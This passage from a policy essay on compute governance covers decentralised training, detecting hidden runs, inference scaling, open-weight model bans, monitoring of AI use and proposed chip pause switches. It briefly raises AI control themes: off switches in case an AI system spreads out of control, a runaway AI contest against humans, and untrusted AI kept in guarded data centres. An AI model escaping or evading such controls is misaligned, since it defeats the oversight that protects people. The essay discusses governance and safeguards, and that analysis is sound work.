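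Restrictions on human researchers would work much less well if AI systems took over the research. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could try out many datasets and keep the ones that worked. Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at around 15 per cent if AI research becomes automated. With that gain, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year would take 10^21 at the end, or less than two days on 16 H100s. No regulator could lower a threshold fast enough to keep up, so regulators would have to step in at the company doing the automated research before the new methods got out.

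## Does training across many sites escape oversight?

Distributed training spreads a training run over many buildings. Unlike better algorithms, it doesn't reduce the compute the run needs. Governments can find a huge data centre from its power connection or a satellite image, but they might not notice the same chips in a hundred ordinary buildings.

### Why large runs kept their chips together

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes different data, calculates how its copy should change, and sends that change to the others. Every group then applies the average of these changes, so the copies are identical again before the next step. The chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model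 Training* explains that adding chips to a run increases the amount of data they have to move each second. Developers have therefore put the chips in one place and connected them with very fast cables, which can carry about a thousand times as much data as an internet connection between distant sites.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take with the ordinary method over home internet connections, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the exchange at each step would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

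### Training alone for H steps

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The sites exchange updates much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and shares the result.
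4. The system averages these changes and uses the average to update the starting parameters. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works better than simple averaging.
5. Every site loads the new parameters and begins again.

With M sites, the average in step 4 is

average change = (1 ÷ M) × the sum, over all M sites, of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. DiLoCo's developers set H as high as 500 with only a small loss of performance. That would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten, which is still far too long, so developers also shrink the messages. They round the numbers to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues.

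The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and the average of several good changes isn't always a good change. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites, and the loss in efficiency seems to be smaller for larger models.

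### How big have these runs become?

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run on three continents with hardware from 30 providers and at most 112 H100 chips at a time. Each site trained on its own for about 38 minutes between exchanges with the others. The chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing when the run crossed continents, and 96 per cent when all the sites were in the United States. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

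Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters, took eight times as much compute, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join the training without approval and rewarded participants through a blockchain. In each round, the sites trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. A validator program checked whether each contribution improved the model on a sample of data. About 17 participants contributed in an average round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

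The finished model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. That is impressive for a model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust each other, but Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then. The participants also used data-centre hardware rather than home computers, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer than the H100.

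Google has tested a version called Decoupled DiLoCo, in which sites do not wait for each other, so if one fails, the others continue and it catches up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports similar performance to conventional training at every model size compared directly, up to 9 billion parameters.

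All these runs are much smaller than the leading companies' runs. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale in July 2026. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, mainly because the networks would struggle to get enough chips.

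A network can matter for regulation without catching up with the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. With another year of 20-fold growth, the record for decentralised training would be close to the EU's threshold by spring 2027. Epoch AI estimates, based on the size of earlier volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, that decentralised projects could eventually use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did at the end of 2025.

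Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute. A model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate sites can generate these attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Transformer warns that if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, developers may have less need for the big sites and fibre-optic cables that governments can easily see.

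### Who is doing the training?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers often confuse "distributed" training, which one organisation coordinates across distant sites, with "decentralised" training, in which a community supplies the hardware and nobody is in central control. The difference matters because oversight depends on having somebody to hold responsible.

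Large companies distribute training mostly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The average site would still draw more than 800 megawatts, which would make it easy to find.

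The companies are easy to identify too. Lennart Heim and the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even with all their sites combined. Governments could track their chip purchases and cloud rentals, but would have to add up a company's linked sites instead of judging each one separately. Estimates of what a country can train would also have to change. For example, the size of China's largest data centre is a weaker guide to the country's largest possible training run if Chinese companies can connect several sites.

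Open volunteer networks are usually visible as well, because they need to attract participants. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and Covenant-72B's blockchain recorded who took part. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can assemble enough compute for a powerful model. Loose federations could undermine that assumption even while operating openly. A law that imposes duties on "the developer" would need to specify whether that means the organiser, the 70 contributors or all of them.

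Volunteer networks could also be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a "no off-switch" problem, in which a fully decentralised network keeps running after some machines leave. No training network had reached that point when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B still depended on a validator to choose the contributions, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. A government that wanted to stop the run could have approached Cloudflare or whoever ran the validator.

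Kryś and colleagues note that decentralised training could let people contribute to a model without handing over private data, and could keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Banning volunteer training regardless of size would give up those benefits even where the model posed little danger.

Only a secret network of small sites directly breaks the assumption that large training runs are visible. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses modelling extrapolated from much smaller experiments and finds that governments can no longer safely rely on visibility alone.

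A secret network would still need a source of chips, and Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, say it couldn't keep pace with the legal projects. That is less reassuring if a model well behind the frontier could cause a catastrophe.

### Could people use phones and laptops instead?

Plan A estimates that a frontier run would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The share is so high partly because these devices have little memory and slow connections, which make them much less useful together than their combined speed suggests.

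The estimate is for a frontier model, and older capabilities take less compute to reproduce over time. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year, matching today's frontier four years from now would take between 0.06 and 0.12 per cent of today's devices. Assuming there are about 8 billion phones and computers, that is still 5 to 10 million devices.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, shows that a network of roughly this size is possible. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors, though Kryś and colleagues caution that its calculations are very different from AI training. Folding@home recruited its volunteers openly, and a consumer network that trained a powerful model would probably be public for the same reason. Governments would then have to decide whether to stop it, which is politically harder than finding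 it.

### How could governments find a hidden run?

Rahman recommends combining a chip register with rewards for whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary investigation. A register is especially useful because distributed training wastes some compute, so a hidden network needs more chips than a single data centre doing the same work, and its operator has more of them to account for. Location verification would help keep the register accurate, but many chips already in use can't support it.

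Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose a distributed run than a conventional one, because more sites need more people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman wants another programme to cover unauthorised training runs.

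Inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice after a tip. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities this way 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Finding one site could provide evidence about the rest. But inspectors would need to coordinate their visits, because newer methods let training continue after some sites drop out. Investigators could also look for unexplained purchases of hardware, as they do for people who split up bank deposits.

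Cloud records would help less if a customer split a run across several providers. Ansari notes that workload classification becomes less accurate when each provider sees only part of the run.

| Measure | Whom it watches | What the government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owners of AI chips, mostly companies | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| Whistleblower rewards | Employers, through their own staff | Whatever an employee decides to report |
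| Short-notice inspections | Sites known or suspected to hold chips | What hardware is there and perhaps what it is doing |
| Ordinary investigation | Suspected companies and people | Purchases, payments and possibly communications |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Potentially every internet user | Who exchanges data with whom, and how much |

Rahman rejects internet traffic monitoring. Limits on internet speeds would affect every household, and Rahman rejects those too, calling the burden "extreme".

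The recommended measures mostly involve monitoring firms. Ordinary investigation can be very intrusive for the people involved, but it starts with some reason to suspect them, so it isn't mass surveillance. Whistleblower rewards don't require routine collection of information about anyone, although they may encourage some false accusations. A chip register could extend monitoring to individuals if it included very small holdings. For example, listing everyone with a powerful graphics card would create a database of gamers, artists and students.

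These measures would also work less well against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose employees may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority. The chip register gets a medium rating against states. An agreement between countries would therefore depend more on inspections and intelligence gathering.

### Has oversight become more invasive?

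In 2023, critics of compute monitoring predicted that researchers might learn to train models over the internet. Watching special chips in data centres would then no longer be enough, and the critics expected surveillance proposals to become more invasive.

They were partly right. President Biden's order, issued that October, covered clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s. Two years later, Scher and colleagues proposed registering clusters about 6,000 times smaller, partly to make distributed training difficult, according to Rahman. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because the lower threshold came from researchers who want to halt the race to superintelligence rather than from a government. But success in distributed training has clearly given supporters of strict limits a reason to look at smaller sites.

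The laws in force have changed much less. Neither the EU nor California has added a register of small clusters. November's American export rule counts linked data centres together, but it affects only data-centre operators and their suppliers. Governments may have done little because decentralised runs are still so small. A dangerous model trained over the internet would put them under much more pressure to act.

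Rahman's main objection to traffic monitoring is that it probably wouldn't work, so the rejection is also less reassuring than it sounds. If somebody found a reliable way to recognise training from internet traffic, only the privacy objection would remain.

For now, the extra scrutiny would fall mainly on organisations that own data-centre chips, because even volunteer networks need them for their largest runs. The critics' prediction would become much more serious if ordinary computers could do the same work. Governments would then have to either extend the register to people's homes or accept that some large training runs would go unseen.

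## What changes when capability comes from running models?

A model's abilities depend partly on how much compute people use to run it. Since late 2024, AI companies have improved results by using more compute for each answer, called inference scaling. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies and can detect mistakes in them. A user can also run a model on the same problem a thousand times and keep the best answer, or divide a large job among many copies. None of these methods needs a larger training run, so a rule that counts only training FLOP doesn't account for the gains they produce.

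### How much does extra inference help?

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured the trade-off from published test results. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70 per cent with roughly 111,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens, or about 14 times as many. (The post itself gives a ratio of about 25, which doesn't match its token counts.)

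Extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains until scores stopped rising. Models with more training also did better at any given number of tokens. But the point at which extra tokens stop helping has generally moved up over time, so newer models can make use of more inference. The data are thin, and most training figures for closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts at the same problem, which may be the easiest way to use a lot of compute.

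The gains from extra inference vary by task. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern is general, then on the hardest problems extra inference is a poor substitute for training, which would slightly strengthen the case for training thresholds.

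### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that inference scaling threatened to "break" the use of training thresholds. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual, the formula gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. This exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, although the training run alone used only 1% of the threshold.

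Eight months later, Ord softened the claim in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which says that inference scaling will "complicate" thresholds and gives reasons to keep them. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. A regulator could also add a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated.

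Ruiloba Portilla thinks the data weaken Ord's original worry. The two nearly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute, but they differ on how far the exchange can go. Ruiloba Portilla's published ratio of 25 implies an exponent of about 0.7, the same as Ord's, and the token counts imply a slightly higher one. In the GPQA result, inference replaces one factor of ten in training compute, while Ord's example needs three in a row. The plateaus suggest that replacing three would be difficult with current methods, but they don't rule it out.

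DeepSeek-R1 already illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a third of the EU's threshold. The comparison shows that a model well below the threshold could compete with the frontier of its time, but not how much training the extra reasoning replaced, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

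One proposed fix is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding their logarithms, each with its own weight. The sum might predict capability better, but it would make a poor legal threshold. A developer knows its training compute before it releases a model, but inference compute depends on what each customer does afterwards, so a regulator would have to monitor customers to apply the rule.

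Two of Caparelli Piochi's proposals don't require anyone to see users' questions. Developers would declare the largest amount of reasoning their service allows, and evaluators would test the model for dangerous capabilities at that level. A third proposal, to keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, would expose much more.

Companies can also use inference to train better models. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer lets a model reason for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players at Go this way. Ord notes that such inference counts towards the EU AI Act's training threshold, but that the Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore use a much stronger model privately without outsiders knowing. It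 is unclear how well the method works for language models. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would restrict the method by banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

### How many copies can a cluster run?

Inference scaling also makes a capable model more expensive to use, which helps anyone who oversees hardware. A rough formula shows how many copies of a model can work at the same time:

copies = chips × FLOP per second from each chip ÷ (2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second for each copy)

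Ord uses 10^12 parameters as a rough figure for a GPT-4-level model. During inference, chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If an H100 therefore runs at a tenth of its peak speed, or 10^14 FLOP per second, it can run one copy of the model, assuming the model uses all its parameters for every token and each copy writes 50 tokens a second.

| Hardware | Copies at once | Tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each | Tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each |
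|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored) | 16 | 69,000 | 690 |
| 760 H100s (November's export threshold) | 760 | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 43 million | 430,000 |
| 1 million H100s (low estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025) | 1 million | 4.3 billion | 43 million |

If a model needs a hundred times as many tokens per task, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. This matters for any danger that requires many AI agents, such as thousands of them attacking computer networks or doing AI research. A group with 16 chips couldn't do either on the scale of a large company, even with a stolen copy of the best model. Ord argues that stealing a model's parameters therefore becomes less valuable, because the thief still has to pay to run the model.

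The table is much less reassuring about dangers that require only a few good answers. In a month, 16 H100s could make more than 20,000 long attempts at one problem. Ord's later paper makes this exception for someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon. That person doesn't need a million copies of a model, and inference scaling increases the number of models that might be good enough.

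Large-scale inference still depends on scarce hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. But operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, because separate copies of a model don't have to exchange updates. More companies can therefore supply it, which Ord expects to make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

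Costs are also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or by 27 using a different average that excludes one outlier. Smaller, more efficient models account for part of the drop. The larger gpt-oss model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so by the same formula one H100 could run nearly 200 copies, though its memory would probably limit it to fewer. A cap on chips therefore limits copies of the newest models much more effectively than copies of older or smaller ones.

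### What if the model is already public?

An open-weight model on hardware that nobody monitors is the hardest case for compute oversight. The developer can't withdraw the model, no cloud company needs to be involved, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on its general capability index. The gap seems to be somewhat larger in hacking, where a free model without safeguards could do a lot of damage. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this gap at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model.

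The hardware a model needs depends mainly on its size. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the smaller gpt-oss model takes up about 11 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The larger one takes up about 59 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. Both date from 2025, and today's best open models can be much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. With the same compression, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need 18 H100s to hold it.

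Kimi K3 would not quite fit on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. It would fit easily on 16 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory. A limit based only on processing speed would allow either set of chips, so an agreement meant to restrict inference would need to limit memory too.

Few people own machines like these, but renting 18 H100s at $2 per chip per hour costs only about $860 a day. November's export rule starts at more than 40 times that many chips. A lower threshold for customer checks would cover some of these renters, along with many small companies and university labs, but not people who run smaller models at home.

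A lead of four to seven months may be long enough to fix many software flaws, but developing a vaccine or a new system for screening DNA orders would take longer.

### Should governments ban new open-weight models?

Plan A, the agreement that *AI 2040* recommends, would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander admits that the ban would reduce freedom but argues that it requires no surveillance, because governments would enforce it at the few companies able to train such models.

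Alexander also thinks open models might disappear anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may be unwilling to give away a model that costs $10 billion. Governments are becoming more cautious too. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. No developer could make such a promise about a model that anyone can modify. In July, Alexander expected open models to match Fable within 6 to 12 months.

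The ban would harm competition and privacy. Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter that open-weight models create competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as AI developers, and let customers keep control of their data. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because it rents out the hardware that many of these customers would use. But it is right about data. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send confidential records to an AI company.

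Defenders of open weights make an argument similar to the one for strong encryption. Most people may never run a model at home, but everybody benefits from being able to switch to one if companies or governments start reading their conversations. Plan A would gradually remove that option, because old open models would fall further behind.

Plan A proposes replacing open weights with open algorithms. Developers would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough compute could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. This might prevent a monopoly, but it would not let a hospital run a frontier model on its own machines. Alexander is less optimistic than Plan A, because a government could adopt the ban on open weights and leave out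 the duty to publish.

A permanent ban on every new open-weight model seems broader than the evidence supports, because many open models are useful and far from dangerous. Governments could instead require that, before publishing a model, developers test it with its safeguards removed and with plenty of inference compute. The standard would have to be strict, because a test might miss a dangerous capability that users later discover with better methods, and nobody can recall a published model. One of Plan A's co-authors has said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, which makes the narrower rule easier to recommend.

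Any such rule would need China's cooperation, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. The United States could stop American cloud companies from offering these models, but Alexander doubts this would achieve much.

### What can governments oversee at the point of use?

Ansari sorts 20 ways of overseeing inference by how ready they are for use. Fifteen rely on technology that major AI companies already sell or run. Two more could be ready in two or three years, another two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one has no working version. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven and agreed on five. The table groups the main options by what they reveal.

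| Mechanism | Readiness | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts and rate limits | In use | How much each account uses |
| Account checks and access rules | In use | Who the customer is and which models they can use |
| Records of where requests go | In use | Which region served a request |
| Filters on questions and answers | In use | What people ask and what the model replies |
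| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | In use | The steps behind an answer, often including the user's information |
| Attestation of the running model | 2 to 3 years | Which model is running; the conversation can stay private |
| Cryptographic proof of each answer | 5 to 10 years | That a particular model produced the answer, but not the question |

Token counts reveal little about a person, but unlike filters, which process the text itself, they can't distinguish a novelist from someone planning an attack. The bottom two options protect privacy well, but they only prove which model answered. They would help an inspector confirm that a data centre was running an approved model, but not detect misuse of that model.

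Nearly all of these methods depend on an honest provider. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs models on its own hardware. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no provider to monitor it, and Ansari concludes that governments would have to fall back on controlling the chips.

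Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting. The comparison is right for any method that examines content. A phone company's bills show who called whom and for how long, but a chatbot company's filters process the conversation itself.

### When does this become surveillance of users?

OpenAI already does this kind of monitoring. Before the February 2026 shooting in Canada, it reviewed the attacker's account and banned it over posts describing scenarios of gun violence. Its leaders decided not to alert the police because the posts did not meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should pass such material to the police.

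No form of compute oversight would have identified this user, because a few violent conversations use very little compute and the attacker didn't need a frontier model to write them. OpenAI noticed the account because of what the user wrote. Its employees then had to judge whether the writing was a fantasy, a story or a plan.

Lowering the threshold for reporting, as Canada understandably wanted, would produce many mistaken reports because AI companies have so many users. Suppose a company with a billion users wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them each year. The police would receive 100,000 mistaken reports. If the company also reported ten people who were really planning an attack, it would have reported 10,000 innocent people for each of them. A legal duty to report would probably lead companies to report even more people out of caution, as it did with banks.

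Screening everybody's conversations to find a few dangerous people is mass surveillance, even when a company does it for good reasons. It may sometimes be justified, for example to detect requests for help with biological weapons. But a government should have to defend it as monitoring of users, not as a small extension of rules about chips.

Alexander argues that Plan A would improve on this situation because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI services. If OpenAI had kept no conversations, its employees would have had little to review or debate. An automatic filter could still have blocked the answer or raised an alarm before the system deleted the text. The rule prevents companies and governments from searching old conversations, but doesn't necessarily stop them from checking new ones.

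Some services already offer approved business customers the option of having no logs kept. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs of developers' usage for 30 days, but customers can apply for zero retention. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models.

Plan A's fully private services would also be small. With the trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, their limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents is enough for about 430 million short answers a day, or less than half an answer for each of a billion users. A model as efficient as the larger gpt-oss could give each user about 85 short answers a day. Neither model could give every user one answer a day if each answer took 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

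People who wanted privacy would therefore have to use weaker models or ask less of them, while businesses and governments used far more capable ones on monitored hardware. Today, people who don't trust the available services can run an open model themselves. If governments adopted both the ban on new open models and the limit on private inference, users would have much less protection against a government that later decided to read their conversations.

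## What could a temporary chokepoint buy time for?

Most supporters of compute oversight accept that it will gradually stop working as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Until then, it can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The delay is worth having if people use it to build protections that still work afterwards.

In 2023 Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the standard case for governing compute, said the "compute governance era" had perhaps a decade or two left. He estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. He wanted a register of everyone who had more than 5,000 chips.

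Heim proposed relying on defence after the chokepoint ends. Large companies and governments would use their lead in AI to detect and block attacks. In the most extreme version, defensive AI systems would fight hostile ones across the internet, too fast for people to follow. Heim found that prospect more frightening than reassuring, though he thought defence might be more manual. He also wanted data centres to have an emergency off switch in case an AI system spread out of control.

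### A pause button for industrial chips

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests preparing to switch off enough AI chips to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. The title refers to defensive acceleration, his name for speeding up technologies that protect people. Governments would do this only if AI close to superintelligence began to do things that risked a catastrophe. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he offers no evidence for that ratio.

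Manufacturers would add a small security chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. Every week, three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each sign a message. Hardware that didn't receive all three signatures would stop working.

Buterin's message would work on every chip. The time-limited licences described earlier, by contrast, include a random number from one particular chip, so a licensing body can renew one owner's chips and not another's. If the three bodies wanted to keep one army's data centre running during a pause, they would have to sign a message that any other owner could copy. They might still pass it to the army in secret, so Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain.

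Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence. Governments usually exempt their own militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from safety laws.

Buterin would try liability first. California's failed SB 1047 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he thinks it was too closely tied to the technology of the time. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and reasoning models moved costs from training to inference. A rule that whoever causes damage must pay for it doesn't depend on how developers build AI.

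Buterin would put much of the liability on users, because they decide what the AI does, and some on the companies that develop or offer it, because they have more money. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI system used it to cause a catastrophe. That would give a hospital, for example, a reason to secure its computers without anyone having to monitor its staff or customers, although holding it liable sounds harsh.

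Liability is an incomplete safeguard because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and courts have little power over an army. Buterin acknowledges the problem with armies and would turn to the hardware switch only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough.

The switch also has practical problems. Engineers would first have to develop the mechanism, and chips already in use don't have the security chip. If the world's stock of AI compute grows fourfold a year, new chips would make up 90 per cent of it about 20 months after every factory began to fit the mechanism, and 99 per cent after about 40 months. Even a 99 per cent cut to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave 200,000, and one developer with all of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half. The cut would therefore slow AI down without keeping everyone below a threshold. Buterin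 himself claims that having 10 to 100 times less compute could decide whether a runaway AI system wins or loses a fast contest against humans.

It would also switch off most of the AI services that people and businesses use. Buterin says that having the switch would do little harm, but that holds only while nobody uses it. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that he repeated the idea in December 2025 as an alternative to Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. According to Coinlive, when a critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it would be very hard but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

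A milder measure would leave the chips running and change what companies do with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. Companies would log each workload, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

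That cut would reduce research compute by a factor of 3.3. A company whose fleet grew fourfold a year would regain its original research compute in about ten months, so the permitted share would have to keep falling. The example log also has a column for the user behind each workload, and a law would need to say who could read that column.

### How long does Plan A expect to have?

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would use a longer delay for research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society "more time to prepare". In the scenario, developers keep improving AI until the mid-2030s, then pause when it is about as capable as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They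 work inside guarded data centres because nobody yet knows whether to trust them.

Several things limit how long a chokepoint can last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the most serious. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander therefore wants the work finished within a decade or two. A covert project using hidden chips might take somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Within a few decades, academic-grade hardware might be able to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could then no longer find every machine that mattered. Alexander adds that delay is also dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while the world waits for AI that might have prevented it.

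The estimate for academic hardware depends on slow algorithmic progress. Suppose the first dangerous system takes 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times California's threshold. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, then after about 12 years 16 H100s could train an equivalent system within a year. If it fell by a factor of 1.5, reaching that point would take about 32 years. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and relies on additional chips for most of its gains. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, someone who had helped produce the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips instead, and thought this alone could often buy 15 to 30 years.

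The estimate that a covert project would take a decade depends on different assumptions, namely that inventing better AI requires far more experiments than the project has compute to run, and that few of the legal projects' discoveries reach it. The project would have plenty of compute for a large training run. The scenario gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform roughly 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 60 times California's threshold. *Additional research for Plan A* says that AI Futures Project team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that there is still "substantial uncertainty".

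Politics could end the delay much sooner. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. If the deal did happen, the plan's authors give it only about an even chance of lasting ten years without serious trouble, so anyone using the delay should do the most urgent work first.

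### Adaptation buffers

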